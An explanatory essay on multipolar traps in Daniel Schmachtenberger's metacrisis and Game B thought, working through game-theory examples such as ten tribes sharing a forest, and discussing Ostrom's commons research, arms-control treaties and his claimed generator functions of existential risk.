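# Multipolar Traps in Metacrisis and Game B Thought

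## The people, the term and the idea of a metacrisis

A multipolar trap is a situation in which each party does what is best for itself, and all end up worse off than they could have been. Fishing fleets are in one when they empty a sea they would all rather keep stocked, and so are rival states that spend heavily on weapons and end up no safer. Economists and political scientists have long studied such cases under names such as the tragedy of the commons, the arms race and the race to the bottom. Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American speaker on the future of civilization, argues that these traps, combined with increasingly powerful technology, lie behind the many ways humanity could destroy itself, and that only a redesign of civilization would remove them. The argument circulates mostly in podcasts and online video, among loosely connected groups who speak of a "metacrisis" and of "Game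 B", their name for a cooperative civilization that might replace the present one.

### Four basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity could never recover. Commonly cited examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence beyond human control.

An externality is a harm or benefit that an action brings to people who took no part in the decision. A factory that vents smoke over a town, for example, saves money on filters but makes residents ill. Schmachtenberger uses the word more broadly. He told the hosts of Future Thinkers, a podcast about technology and society, that every win-lose contest has a narrow set of measures that define winning, and that whatever lies outside those measures is an externality. By that definition, teenage depression is an externality of Facebook's effort to keep users on its site.

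The prisoner's dilemma comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The police question two prisoners separately. If both keep silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, the witness goes free and the silent partner serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Whatever the other does, each prisoner serves one year less by testifying. So both testify and serve two years each, although they would have served only one each if both had kept silent. Game theorists call keeping silent "cooperating" and testifying "defecting".

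An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, because either prisoner could gain by breaking a mutual silence. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Some games have more than one equilibrium. For example, drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and a country that wants to change sides has to move everyone at once.

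Schmachtenberger sees game theory as part of the problem as well as a way to describe it. In *Existential Risk*, a page on his site Civilization Emerging, he argues that science gave humanity a solid theory of causes, and with it great power, but no equally solid theory of how to choose, so people fell back on game theory. Playing by its rules creates what he calls generator functions, underlying dynamics that each produce many different risks.

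### From "Moloch" to "multipolar trap"

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014) popularized the phrase "multipolar trap". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, posted the essay on the blog Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014. He asked who keeps a system going when everyone inside it hates it, and answered with Moloch, the devouring god of a 1955 poem by Allen Ginsberg. He wrote that nobody literally believes in the demon, but that picturing the system as an agent makes it easier to notice that no agent is in charge. He then worked through fourteen cases, from sweatshops to scientific journals that cannot reform their own standards, and called them multipolar traps without defining the phrase. In international relations, "multipolar" describes a world with several great powers and no ruler.

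Schmachtenberger was using the term "multipolar trap" by the time of his Future Thinkers conversation, which took place after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data. He introduced it there alongside the tragedy of the commons. On The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 7*), he presented it as a generalization of commons tragedies, arms races and races to the bottom. He did not name a source for the term either time, though he does credit people for other ideas. Earlier in the talk with Rutt, he said that the philosopher Forrest Landry had helped him see how technology differs from biological evolution, and he attributed a remark about evolutionary niches to the biologist Bret Weinstein. He seems to have taken "multipolar trap" for common vocabulary. Rutt called the idea a slight generalization of existing game theory and recommended Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action*,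 a book on why small groups with a strong interest tend to beat large groups with a weak one.

Alexander's influence on Schmachtenberger is therefore an inference, though a good one. *Metacrisis*, an overview essay in the newsletter The Wider Angle, rates the influence as likely and cites a 2020 YouTube video, "Converting Moloch from Sith to Jedi", where Schmachtenberger refers to Moloch. On The Great Simplification's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), he spoke of "Moloch-y behaviors" and explained Moloch by comparison with Adam Smith's invisible hand. He said that both are gods people imagine behind a result nobody chose, and that Smith thought his was roughly a good one.

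Elsewhere, "Moloch" and "the multipolar trap" have become names for the same thing. When Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player, posted her TED talk about Moloch and AI, she gave "the multipolar trap" as Moloch's other name. The researchers El and Zou took the term "Moloch" from Alexander for a paper on AI agents, according to *Moloch's bargain*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. The post traces the word back through Ginsberg to Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*.

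### The circles and their outlets

Much of Schmachtenberger's thinking exists only as speech. Rutt introduced him to listeners as an independent thinker and a co-founder of Neurohacker Collective, a company that sells supplements. With Zak Stein, a philosopher of education, he also co-founded the Consilience Project and a sister body, the Civilization Research Institute. Their websites hold much of what he has written. Lex Fridman said on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Steering Civilization Away from Self-Destruction* that the Consilience Project aims to improve public sensemaking and dialogue. These circles use "sensemaking" to mean how people work out what is true and what matters before they choose. Jamie Wheal, the host of HomeGrown Humans, described the project as an attempt to improve both the world's information and the decisions that people make together.

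The other outlets belong to Schmachtenberger's interviewers and allies. Jim Rutt, a former technology executive and an early figure in Game B, runs a podcast on which he likes to play the sceptic. Rebel Wisdom was a British interview channel on YouTube, founded by the journalist David Fuller. Perspectiva, based in London, publishes books and essays. Its co-founder Jonathan Rowson is a chess grandmaster who later worked in public policy research. Nate Hagens left a career on Wall Street to study energy and ecology, and hosts The Great Simplification. He likens the world economy to a "superorganism" that consumes energy and materials without anyone steering it. He recorded an eight-part series with Schmachtenberger between 2022 and 2024.

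Joe Lightfoot named this landscape the "liminal web" in 2021. *Mapping an Ecology of Integrative Approaches to Addressing the Meta-Crisis*, a 2025 white paper by Nørgaard, Hedlund and Meglin, uses the name for a set of partly overlapping communities, including Game B, that work on the margins of academia and have received little academic attention. It reports that these communities often do not know about one another's projects, and that when they do, differences in vocabulary hinder communication.

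The rationalist community, which formed around the forum LessWrong and blogs such as Alexander's, shares the liminal web's worry about coordination and about AI. Rationalists argue mainly in writing, in posts that a critic can criticise line by line, while the metacrisis circles favour long conversation. The Great Simplification episode on AI ran for three and a half hours, and a 2023 discussion between Schmachtenberger, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist drew more than 400,000 views on YouTube. Rationalists draw on probability theory, economics and computer science, while the metacrisis circles draw, among other sources, on complexity science, systems ecology, religious traditions of wisdom and Ken Wilber's integral theory, which tries to fit psychology, culture and science into a single scheme.

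*Tasting the Pickle* (Rowson, 2021) shows how much metacrisis writing can differ in style from a LessWrong post. This essay on the state of civilization opens with Rowson's conversion ceremony at a temple office in Kerala, which he underwent so that he could enter a Hindu pilgrimage site with his family. The two traditions still overlap. Alexander interspersed his game theory with lines from Ginsberg, and Schmachtenberger has referred Hagens's listeners to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known rationalist writer on AI. Alexander and Schmachtenberger disagree about the remedy, since Alexander hoped that a superintelligence would do the coordinating and Schmachtenberger expects tyranny from any such concentration of power.

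Recent work by Schmachtenberger is harder to find than work about his ideas. *Metacrisis* cites sources up to 2025, but nothing by him later than the Hagens series. One reference list is not enough to establish that he and his organisations have been quiet in 2025 and 2026. The newer contributions it lists come from people around him and include *From Polycrisis to Metacrisis*, a 2025 white paper by Rufus Pollock and Rosie Bell that disputes his account of the root cause.

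### Metacrisis and polycrisis

"Polycrisis" is an older and better-known word than "metacrisis". Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern used it in their book *Homeland Earth* to argue that the main problem is the entanglement of many vital problems, none of which ranks first. In 2023 the word was common at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It now means a cluster of related global risks that make one another worse, so that they do more damage together than the total they would do separately. For example, a drought raises the price of bread, the high price brings down a government, and refugees strain the country next door.

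"Metacrisis", in the sense that Schmachtenberger made popular, refers to the claim that today's global crises share underlying causes and cannot be solved one by one. This claim is separate from the idea of a polycrisis, in which crises interact, because crises can interact without a common cause or share a cause while hardly interacting. The two ideas also point to different remedies. Governments could in principle deal with a polycrisis by handling each crisis well and watching the links between them. If there is a metacrisis, that would only briefly delay disaster. Schmachtenberger argued on The Jim Rutt Show that if one AI disaster or world war is averted, another scenario soon takes its place because the underlying causes remain.

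Speakers do not always distinguish between the terms. When Hagens recapped their shared ideas in 2023, he offered "metacrisis", "polycrisis" and "human predicament" as labels for the same thing.

The idea of a crisis behind the crises is older than the word. In 1970 the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people, described a "problematique", a system of problems that no one could treat separately. *Metacrisis* found no use of "meta-crisis" in roughly today's sense before a 2011 paper by David Lane and Dimitri van der Leeuw, who traced the financial, energy and climate crises to the way society organises innovation. Around 2015 the term appeared independently in two places. The theologian John Milbank and the political theorist Adrian Pabst wrote of a "meta-crisis of liberalism", and Nicholas Hedlund and colleagues used the word in an anthology that brought together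 integral theory and critical realism, the philosophy of Roy Bhaskar. The term passed from this second group into the liminal web, and Stein, who contributed to the anthology, connects it with Schmachtenberger.

### Three uses of the word

Hedlund and his co-authors chose "metacrisis" because they thought "polycrisis" left out the "interior" world of meaning, belief and worldview. Political, economic and ecological crises, they wrote, occur within this world, which shapes how people see them and respond. In a later thesis Hedlund placed the causes in psychological, cultural, biological and socio-ecological dimensions. *Metacrisis* raises the worry that a metacrisis with causes everywhere is hard to distinguish from a polycrisis, and Hedlund answers that the inner dimension marks the difference. In the 2025 white paper he and his colleagues also rank the two words by stage of mental development,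 with "polycrisis" at the postmodern stage and "metacrisis" at the integrative stage above it, where they place their own school. That ranking does little to separate the concepts. They concede in the same paper that many people who say "polycrisis" have deep common causes in mind, and that the choice of word often depends on the speaker's social circle.

Rowson doubts that there is such a thing as *the* metacrisis. His essay describes a climate emergency, which calls for immediate action, and a political and economic crisis, which calls for a change of system. It distinguishes both from several metacrises, which raise the question of who is to do all this and in what spirit. He groups the metacrises into four kinds. The socio-emotional kind is the lack of any global "we" that people feel part of, and the educational kind is how much people everywhere have to learn. The epistemic kind concerns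 self-defeating political logics, and the spiritual kind is a disenchanted view of the world. Pressed for a short definition on The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 041*, he said he did not really have one, then offered a crisis of perception and understanding inside the other crises. He added that the word is cold and obscure to the general public, so he prefers to say that humanity is in a pickle.

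Schmachtenberger looks for the causes in the structure of incentives. He told Hagens that the metacrisis is a "risk singularity", in which the same drivers feed so many dangers that removing any one danger changes little. He described those drivers on The Jim Rutt Show as rivalry multiplied by technology, and with Hagens as the pursuit of narrow goals. The second description comes close to the belief that all major problems stem from a single cause, which Nørgaard and colleagues list as a fallacy.

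The three disagree mostly about which comes first, the mind or the incentives. Schmachtenberger grants that psychology matters, but in the discussion with Vervaeke and McGilchrist he doubted that teaching wisdom can work on a large scale while competition rewards the opposite. *Metacrisis* illustrates the point with an AI company that adopts a wise and careful culture and loses its market to a faster rival. Pollock and Bell reply that beliefs, such as faith in material progress and the idea that humans stand apart from nature, come first. Rowson draws on Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied how real communities manage shared resources. Some of these communities solve their collective problems, and he thinks that feeling, learning and shared understanding are a large part of how. Ostrom's cases count against any claim that incentives always prevail, but they are weaker evidence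 about rival companies or states, which have no local community to answer to.

From here on, "metacrisis" has Schmachtenberger's meaning unless otherwise noted, the claim that the crises share underlying causes. Of the three uses, only his requires multipolar traps, which provide a large part of his explanation for why people keep producing dangers that none of them wants. Rowson could still describe a crisis of perception, and Hedlund a crisis of worldview, without them.

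## What a multipolar trap is

Schmachtenberger defined a multipolar trap on Future Thinkers using terms from mathematical optimization. Each agent pursues a "local optimum", the best result within its own reach, and this leads to the "global minimum for the whole", the worst result for everyone together.

In the first case, neighbouring tribes share a forest. One tribe needs little timber now and would like to keep the forest, because its members grew up there and enjoy the animals. But it expects the other tribes to cut. If it held back, that would not save the forest, and the others could use the wood they took to gain an advantage in trade or war. So the tribe cuts as fast as it can, the others reason the same way, and the forest they all wanted to keep disappears.

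The second case is AI weapons, such as drones that recognise faces. Schmachtenberger said that nobody, however rich or powerful, would be safe in a world with such drones, and that states are developing them anyway. He thinks a treaty would not help, because each side expects the other to break it in secret and fears losing a world war to whoever gets the technology first. So states either sign and cheat while spying on one another, or do not sign at all.

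Military planners have reasoned this way. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a classic article on why states struggle to cooperate, Jervis (1978) quotes a 1903 British army memo about a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reckoned that if Britain and Russia both built railways there, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but if only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. He therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that the memo's author never mentioned the possibility that neither side might build.

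### Ten tribes and a forest

Suppose ten tribes each decide, once, whether to cut trees or leave them standing. Each tribe that cuts gains 3 units of timber but causes every tribe, including itself, to lose 1 unit in game and clean water.

| Other tribes that cut | Result for a tribe that cuts | Result for a tribe that restrains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −4 |
| 9 | −7 | −9 |

A tribe that cuts gains 3 units of timber and loses 1 as its share of the damage it causes, so it is better off by 2 whatever the others do. So all ten cut and each ends with −7, although each would have had 0 if none had cut.

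Let b be the benefit to the cutter, c the harm that one cutter does to each tribe, and N the number of tribes. A tribe gains by cutting when b > c. If every tribe cuts, each gets b − Nc, which is negative when b < Nc. The tribes are therefore in a trap when c < b < Nc. If b were less than c, self-interested tribes would leave the trees standing. If b were greater than Nc, every tribe would be better off when all of them cut. With timber worth 12 units, for example, each would gain 2 units.

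Whether there is a trap also depends on the size of the group. With a benefit of 3 and a harm of 1, two tribes would each gain 1 unit if both cut, three would break even, and four or more would be in a trap.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* lists three conditions for a many-player prisoner's dilemma in its severe form. Each player does better when more players cooperate, a player always does better by defecting than by cooperating, and each switch from defection to cooperation raises the total. The ten tribes meet all three conditions. Their total is −7 times the number of cutters, so each tribe that stops cutting raises it by 7.

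### Is the outcome really the worst one?

Schmachtenberger's wording is accurate in this example, because universal cutting brings the total to −70, the lowest possible. But damage often levels off once a forest is ruined. Suppose five cutters are enough to ruin it, so that the harm to each tribe stops growing at 5. A tribe still gains by cutting whatever the others do. If all ten cut, each gets 3 − 5 = −2, for a total of −20. If only five cut, those five get −2 each and the other five get −5 each, for a total of −35. The total is higher when all ten cut because the extra five cutters gain timber without adding to the harm. The tribes are still in a trap, because all of them could have had 0, but they do not end at the global minimum.

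Total restraint is not always the best outcome either. The encyclopedia describes a pasture that can feed a few cows without harm, so the herders earn the most in total when some of them graze their animals. If the forest could bear two cutters without damage, the tribes would gain 6 units in total from two cutters and 0 from leaving it untouched. A ban on all cutting would waste that timber, but the tribes would not have to agree on which two may cut.

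All these cases still fit the usual, weaker definition, which requires only that everyone could have done better. A trap in this sense need not be disastrous. Two companies whose advertising cancels out may be in a multipolar trap that costs them only money. Schmachtenberger needs a further argument about technology to connect traps to human extinction.

He also described the trap as a conflict between short-term incentives and long-term wellbeing. This often occurs alongside a conflict between one party and the group, but it is a different problem. A single owner with no rivals can ruin a forest if he cares nothing for the next decade, and the ten tribes can keep cutting even if they foresee the damage perfectly.

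### Temptation or fear

Schmachtenberger called the forest story a "multi-polar prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, a tribe would cut down trees even if it knew all the others would hold back. The tribe in his story might not, since it needs little timber, likes the forest, and cuts largely because it expects the others to.

That sounds more like an assurance game, in which each party would restrain itself if it were sure the others would too. Game theorists also call it the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a hare. Each would rather have a share of the stag but may still chase a hare for fear that someone else will.

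To turn the forest into an assurance game, suppose that it survives only if all ten tribes refrain from cutting, and that a living forest is worth 5 to each of them. If any tribe cuts, those that cut get 3 each and the rest get nothing. Universal restraint is now an equilibrium, because a tribe that cut alone would get 3 instead of 5. So is universal cutting, because a tribe that refrained alone would get nothing. A tribe should refrain only if it thinks the chance that all nine others will do so is above 60 per cent. Even if each of the nine is 90 per cent reliable, the chance that none of them cuts is only about 39 per cent. Each would have to be about 94.5 per cent reliable for that chance to reach 60 per cent.

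Well-meaning tribes can therefore still lose their forest, but this is fairly easy to prevent. Each tribe needs good reason to believe the others will hold back, which open inspections of each other's woodpiles could provide. Punishments are unnecessary because no tribe wants to be the only one cutting. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a tribe that is certain the others will hold back still gains 2 by cutting, so confidence alone does not save the forest.

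The story describes a different game depending on why the tribes want timber for war. If a tribe would use it to conquer neighbours who had held back from cutting, it has a reason to cut even when it trusts them, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it wants timber only as protection against neighbours who cut, it has no reason to cut unless it fears that they will, and the game is a stag hunt. Jervis makes the same distinction between states with offensive reasons to defect and states with only defensive ones. He compares disarmament among contented states to a stag hunt, but he adds that a contented state may get new leaders who want more, and that arms bought for defence often threaten others.

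A single cheat can do more harm in the AI weapons case than in the forest. If one tribe cuts while nine restrain themselves, each of the nine loses 1 unit but is still far better off than if every tribe cut. If one state secretly armed while the others disarmed, it might conquer them all, which would be worse for them than an arms race. The encyclopedia credits the philosopher Philip Pettit with drawing attention to such "foul-dealers".

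### The plough

A multipolar trap can also harm people who refuse to take part. Schmachtenberger illustrated this on The Great Simplification in 2023 with a parable about the plough. A people hunts buffalo and believes in the spirit of the buffalo. When the plough appears, they refuse to use it, because it requires castrating an animal, yoking it and driving it with a whip. They could not treat a buffalo that way all day and still revere it. Other peoples adopt the plough, harvest a large surplus, grow in number and survive the hard years, and they defeat the hunters when the two sides come into conflict. Schmachtenberger calls such a technology "obligate", meaning that everyone must adopt it, or something comparable, because those who refuse lose to those who use it.

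Selection drives this trap, rather than the calculation that drove the one in the forest. Even if the hunters reject the plough on principle for generations, the world will still fill up with people who plough. Similarly, in the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, players with higher payoffs reproduce faster, so defection can spread through a population without anyone choosing it. On Future Thinkers, Schmachtenberger gave a similar account of war, in which some tribes profited from killing their neighbours and the rest then had to arm or die. He said that peoples who put their effort into the arts, education and healthcare lived better lives but were eventually killed by more warlike ones.

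He called the 2023 version of the parable a thought experiment and said that events had not happened exactly like that anywhere. In 2022, on The Great Simplification, he had told it as history. He said that animism, the belief that animals and places have spirits, was nearly universal before the ox-drawn plough and died out almost everywhere after it. He attributed the idea to a book by Ken Wilber and to historians he did not name, and he also linked the plough to patriarchy, private property and social class. The claim about animism is doubtful, at least in so strong a form, because Indian farmers have yoked oxen for thousands of years in a culture where many people hold cattle sacred.

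The argument that some technologies are obligate depends on a large advantage, contact with rivals who use the technology, and the lack of a good substitute, but not on that history. An obligate technology is not necessarily a trap. If the benefit to each user exceeds the combined harm from all users (b greater than Nc in the forest example), everyone has to adopt it and is glad they did. The peoples who ploughed had more food and survived more famines. To count the plough as a trap, one has to judge that what they lost, including the hunters' way of life, was worth more than the surplus.

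### Ways out

Tribes that will meet again can punish one another without any higher authority. Suppose they choose again every year, and each holds back until another tribe cuts, then cuts every year after that. A cheat gains 2 once and then loses 7 in every later year. If d is the chance each year that the tribes will meet again the next, the cheat can expect d/(1 − d) further years on average. Cheating is worthwhile only if 2 is greater than 7d/(1 − d), which means that d must be below 2/9, or about 22 per cent. Restraint can therefore last among tribes that think their chance of sharing the forest again next year is at least 2/9.

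In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) used the same logic to explain how states cooperate with no ruler above them, and stressed that they must be able to tell cooperation from defection. Restraint also requires that the forest grow back and that no cheater gain enough to end the game, as a state would if it conquered its rivals with a secret weapon. Even then, everyone cutting the forest is still an equilibrium, so repeated play makes restraint possible but not certain.

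An agreement settles which outcome the parties should aim for, and that may be enough in an assurance game. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone changes nobody's payoffs, so game theory predicts that everyone will break it. Real people often cooperate more than the theory predicts. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, reports that people who shared a resource in experiments overharvested it less when they could simply talk to one another.

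Enforcement changes the payoffs directly. In the example, a fine above 2 deters cutting if every cutter is caught. If the guards catch only a quarter of cutters, the fine must exceed 8, because a cutter expects to pay only a quarter of it. In general the fine must exceed (b − c)/p, where p is the chance of being caught. Heavier fines can make up for poor verification only to a point, since no tribe can pay more than it owns. Enforcement can also create another trap, because somebody has to pay the guards and each tribe would rather leave that to the others.

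### The missing enforcer

Schmachtenberger said on The Great Simplification in October 2022 that states have learned to solve multipolar traps at home through the rule of law and a monopoly of force. National parks still have their trees, for example, because loggers who cut there go to jail. No comparable power can enforce rules on the states themselves. Nobody can easily punish a country that has nuclear weapons or makes goods that everyone needs, and trying to might do more damage than the original offence. Schmachtenberger does not want a world government, because he sees no way to keep one from becoming corrupt.

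Hagens objected that states often fail at home as well. Germany was importing trainloads of coal and felling old forests during that year's energy crisis, and Brazil was clearing rainforest to grow soybeans. Schmachtenberger replied that global competition drove such choices, because a country that grows more slowly than its rivals loses influence. He said that a state with a monopoly of force can prevent a trap but will not always do so.

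If every domestic failure counts as an international one, it is hard to see what evidence could count against his view that states can solve traps at home. Brazil's record suggests that domestic policy matters a good deal. The country cut Amazon clearing by about four fifths between 2004 and 2012, with satellite monitoring and stricter policing, while facing the same global competition as other countries.

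Since nobody can force the great powers, Schmachtenberger hopes they will accept limits voluntarily, each knowing that the others will too. He thought the United States and China could move the whole world if they agreed. He plans to show leaders how badly things will end otherwise. That could work if the powers are in an assurance game. It is much less promising in the situation he described on Future Thinkers, where each side signs the treaty and secretly cheats, because a side that fully understands the danger can still gain by cheating.

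### Cooperation without a ruler

Ostrom's research is the best-known evidence that people can manage a commons themselves. She challenged the assumption that communities were "incapable of developing their own strategies to avoid tragic ..." (Anderies and Janssen, *Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012)*, 2012). She studied Swiss villagers who share pastures and forests, and farmers in Spain and the Philippines who share irrigation water. Some of these arrangements have lasted for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified the features that the durable ones shared. They set clear limits on who may use the resource, fit the rules to local conditions, give users a say in the rules, watch for breaches and start with small penalties. According to the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, failed commons usually lack such features.

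Small penalties can work because neighbours see most of what goes on. If the tribes caught every cutter, a fine just above 2 would be enough. The users also do much of the guarding themselves. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Ostrom's 2009 award reports that monitoring and enforcement work better when insiders do them than when outsiders do. In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, many people spent their own money to punish free-riders, so paying the guards is less of a problem than the theory suggests.

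So enforcement does not always require an enforcer above the parties, but it does seem to require that they know one another. A 2025 review, *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, supports Ostrom's principles and lists low anonymity and good communication among the reasons they work. States meet that condition better than one might expect, because there are only about two hundred of them and they deal with one another year after year. The bigger differences from villagers are that states can hide more and that one state can do more harm to the rest.

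The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that states can also cooperate successfully. It phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and CFC production has almost stopped, although no world police force enforces the treaty. The treaty restricts trade in these chemicals with non-members, and a fund helps poorer members pay for the change.

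In the forest example, suppose each tribe that restrains also refuses to trade with cutters, and each refusal lowers a cutter's payoff by 0.5. A tribe still gains by cutting if three or fewer of the others restrain, but not if five or more do. The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with a tipping point. Schmachtenberger told Hagens in 2023 that either everybody has to charge the full environmental cost of resources or nobody can. But with a penalty of this kind, about half the parties would be enough to bring in the rest.

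The protocol has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected increase in emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

Schmachtenberger regards the CFC case as "different in kind" from climate change. Only some industries needed CFCs, so governments could replace them without affecting the rest of the economy. Every industry needs energy, and so does every state that wants to keep its position in the world. This reasonably explains the protocol's success, but it changes his claim. States had no enforcer in either case, so much of the difference must come from how much they would lose by holding back.

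Climate agreements also have weaker penalties. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking noted that countries set their own dates for giving up fossil fuels, ranging from 2050 to 2070, and that no real mechanism enforces them. Climate agreements combine costly restraint with weak penalties, so it is unclear from their poor record which of the two matters more.

Nuclear arms control is a harder test, since military power is at stake. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, and they scrapped nearly 2,700 while each other's inspectors watched. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, though treaties account for only part of the decline. Inspection seems to matter a great deal. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for it, and after joining, the Soviet Union ran a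 huge secret germ-weapons programme, much as Schmachtenberger would have predicted.

Jervis helps explain why nuclear agreements could work. He argued that cooperation is easiest when a state would lose little if the other side cheated but a great deal if the arrangement broke down. Two countries that can each retaliate after any attack are roughly in that position, because a few hidden missiles would not let either of them win. As arsenals shrink towards zero, a few hidden missiles matter more, so the last cuts are the hardest to agree on.

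Jervis also warned that leaders cannot bind their successors, and recent history supports this. The United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. In 2023, Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

AI weapons would be harder to control than missiles because inspectors can count silos but have no comparable way to count copies of a program. If Schmachtenberger is right that the first state to develop such weapons could win a world war, no state could risk being cheated even once.

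## The claim that existential risks share a few causes

Schmachtenberger connects multipolar traps to extinction through generator functions, the underlying dynamics that he thinks produce many risks at once. Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, his written summary, names two. One is rivalry multiplied by exponential technology, meaning technology whose power compounds because it helps to build better technology. The other is the growth of fragile, designed systems at the expense of the self-repairing natural systems they depend on. Multipolar traps are part of the problem of rivalry. The damage to natural systems could happen without them, since a world state with no rivals could still exhaust its soil.

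### Rivalry multiplied by technology

Schmachtenberger calls a game rivalrous when a group tries to get ahead in a way that can harm another group or the commons. He said on Future Thinkers that rivals harm each other directly, and harm everyone else indirectly when they compete for scarce resources, pollute, or spread disinformation to protect an advantage. People have done all this for thousands of years, and he thinks armed drones differ from catapults only in power.

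Animals compete too, but they rarely destroy their surroundings. On The Jim Rutt Show, Schmachtenberger attributed this to a balance of power. Mutations occur in lions and gazelles at similar rates, and when lions get slightly faster they catch the slowest gazelles, so the next generation of gazelles is faster too. Human tools, such as mile-long drift nets, improve through ideas, which spread much faster than genes, and one group can have a tool that its prey and enemies have nothing to match. The strongest lion is at most about twice as strong as a typical one, whereas Schmachtenberger put the killing power of a Russian or American president at billions of times that of an ordinary person.

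Inventors do not keep their advantage for long, because rivals see a new weapon or business method in use and copy it, which is easier than inventing it. Each advance ends up raising the power of all sides, so he calls it naive to develop a technology for a good purpose and expect others to use it only for that purpose.

### Complicated systems and open loops

Schmachtenberger distinguishes "complex" systems from "complicated" ones. A complex system organises and repairs itself, as a forest does after a fire or skin does after a cut. People design complicated systems, such as laptops and water mains, and have to repair them when they break. When loggers fell a tree and builders make it into a house, they turn a complex system into a complicated one.

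He also says that natural systems run in closed loops. Dead leaves and animals rot in a forest, and their nutrients go back into the soil. In an open loop, material moves in one direction, so it runs out at one end and piles up at the other. Oil companies drain their wells while carbon dioxide builds up in the air. Farmers use up mined phosphate while fertiliser runs off into the sea and creates dead zones, where fish cannot breathe. Depletion and pollution thus have the same cause, and he thinks that cleaning up one pollutant at a time does not remove it.

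Greater efficiency may not help. If engines need 20 per cent less fuel, Schmachtenberger told Rutt, people find new uses for the cheaper energy and end up consuming more in total. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, though they usually find that the new uses cancel only part of the saving. In his HomeGrown Humans interview on Civilization Emerging, he said that a barrel of oil would cost at least $10,000 if buyers paid for all the environmental costs of extracting and using it. That looks far too high. Burning a barrel releases a little over 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a tonne does about $190 of damage. That makes roughly $80 a barrel, which is still a large cost for buyers to leave to others. He was also counting other pollution and the loss of the oil itself, but to reach $10,000 these would have to cost more than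 a hundred times as much as the climate damage.

He expects this process to end in collapse because the built world is becoming more fragile as it grows. His computer, for example, took six continents to make, so a failure on any of them could stop production. Meanwhile, the damaged biosphere is losing its ability to recover. He argues that earlier civilizations undermined themselves locally, but the present one covers the whole planet.

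The contrast between nature and design is less tidy than he makes it. Coal formed because plants in ancient swamps piled up faster than they decayed. More than two billion years ago, microbes filled the air with oxygen, a waste product that was poisonous to much of the life around them. Human societies, meanwhile, do repair themselves. A burnt house does not rebuild itself, but its owners usually rebuild it, and a town together with its residents is a complex system by his definition. Trade links can also make a society sturdier, since a region whose harvest fails can import grain. The warning about depletion still stands, because life took millions of years to adapt to oxygen, and people who run out of fertile soil cannot wait that long.

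### From two causes to three

Schmachtenberger often restates these causes in other terms. On Future Thinkers he said that groups get less from each new member once they pass a certain size. Suppose ten people produce 100 units, or 10 each, while a hundred people produce only 500, or 5 each. Any ten of the hundred could double their share by leaving. If the larger group would crush anyone who left, those ten can stay and exploit the group, like a manager who chases a bonus at the company's expense. He concluded that such systems always collapse, and that a lasting civilization needs ways of thinking and deciding together that keep improving as more people join.

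He based this on *Scale*, a book by the physicist Geoffrey West, but West's findings are mixed. Companies tend to produce less per employee as they grow, but when a city's population doubles, wages, patents and crime per person all rise by about 15 per cent. Schmachtenberger was talking about systems that people set up deliberately, and most cities grow without a plan. Even so, cities show that large numbers of competing people can become more productive together.

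Another restatement is that humanity has a theory of causes but no theory of choice. A stone hammer, a sword and a gun each add force to the same decision to strike. Science cannot settle whether to strike, so in practice whoever funds the research decides, and the funders are trying to beat their rivals. He says that people with the power of gods need the love and wisdom of gods. Game theory works out which choices serve the aims people already have, so it is misleading to blame it for filling the gap. It may recommend cooperation to players who care about one another, because their payoffs are different.

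The claim has other versions. Schmachtenberger told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the social technologies that guide physical ones have fallen behind. In an earlier interview on Future Thinkers, he described the loss of sensemaking as the real existential risk. Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors*, a list of risks and their drivers, adds perverse incentives, broken feedback loops and short-term decisions, and leaves the list open with "etc."

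With Rutt, he spoke of three generator functions. He added the claim that breaking things is easier than building them, and that people who solve a narrowly defined problem tend to create larger ones. The plough relieved local famines but led to deserts and extinctions. The internal combustion engine rid cities of horse manure but brought climate change and wars over oil. He said he could prove that the three together account for every catastrophic risk, but that doing so would take longer than they had.

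An inventor needs only one design that works, while a safety analyst has to consider everything the design might affect. Schmachtenberger called the analyst's task "NP-hard", a label from computer science for problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. He did not define the task precisely enough for the label to mean much, but the analyst does have the harder task. Rutt agreed, then pointed out that the argument seems to imply never doing anything.

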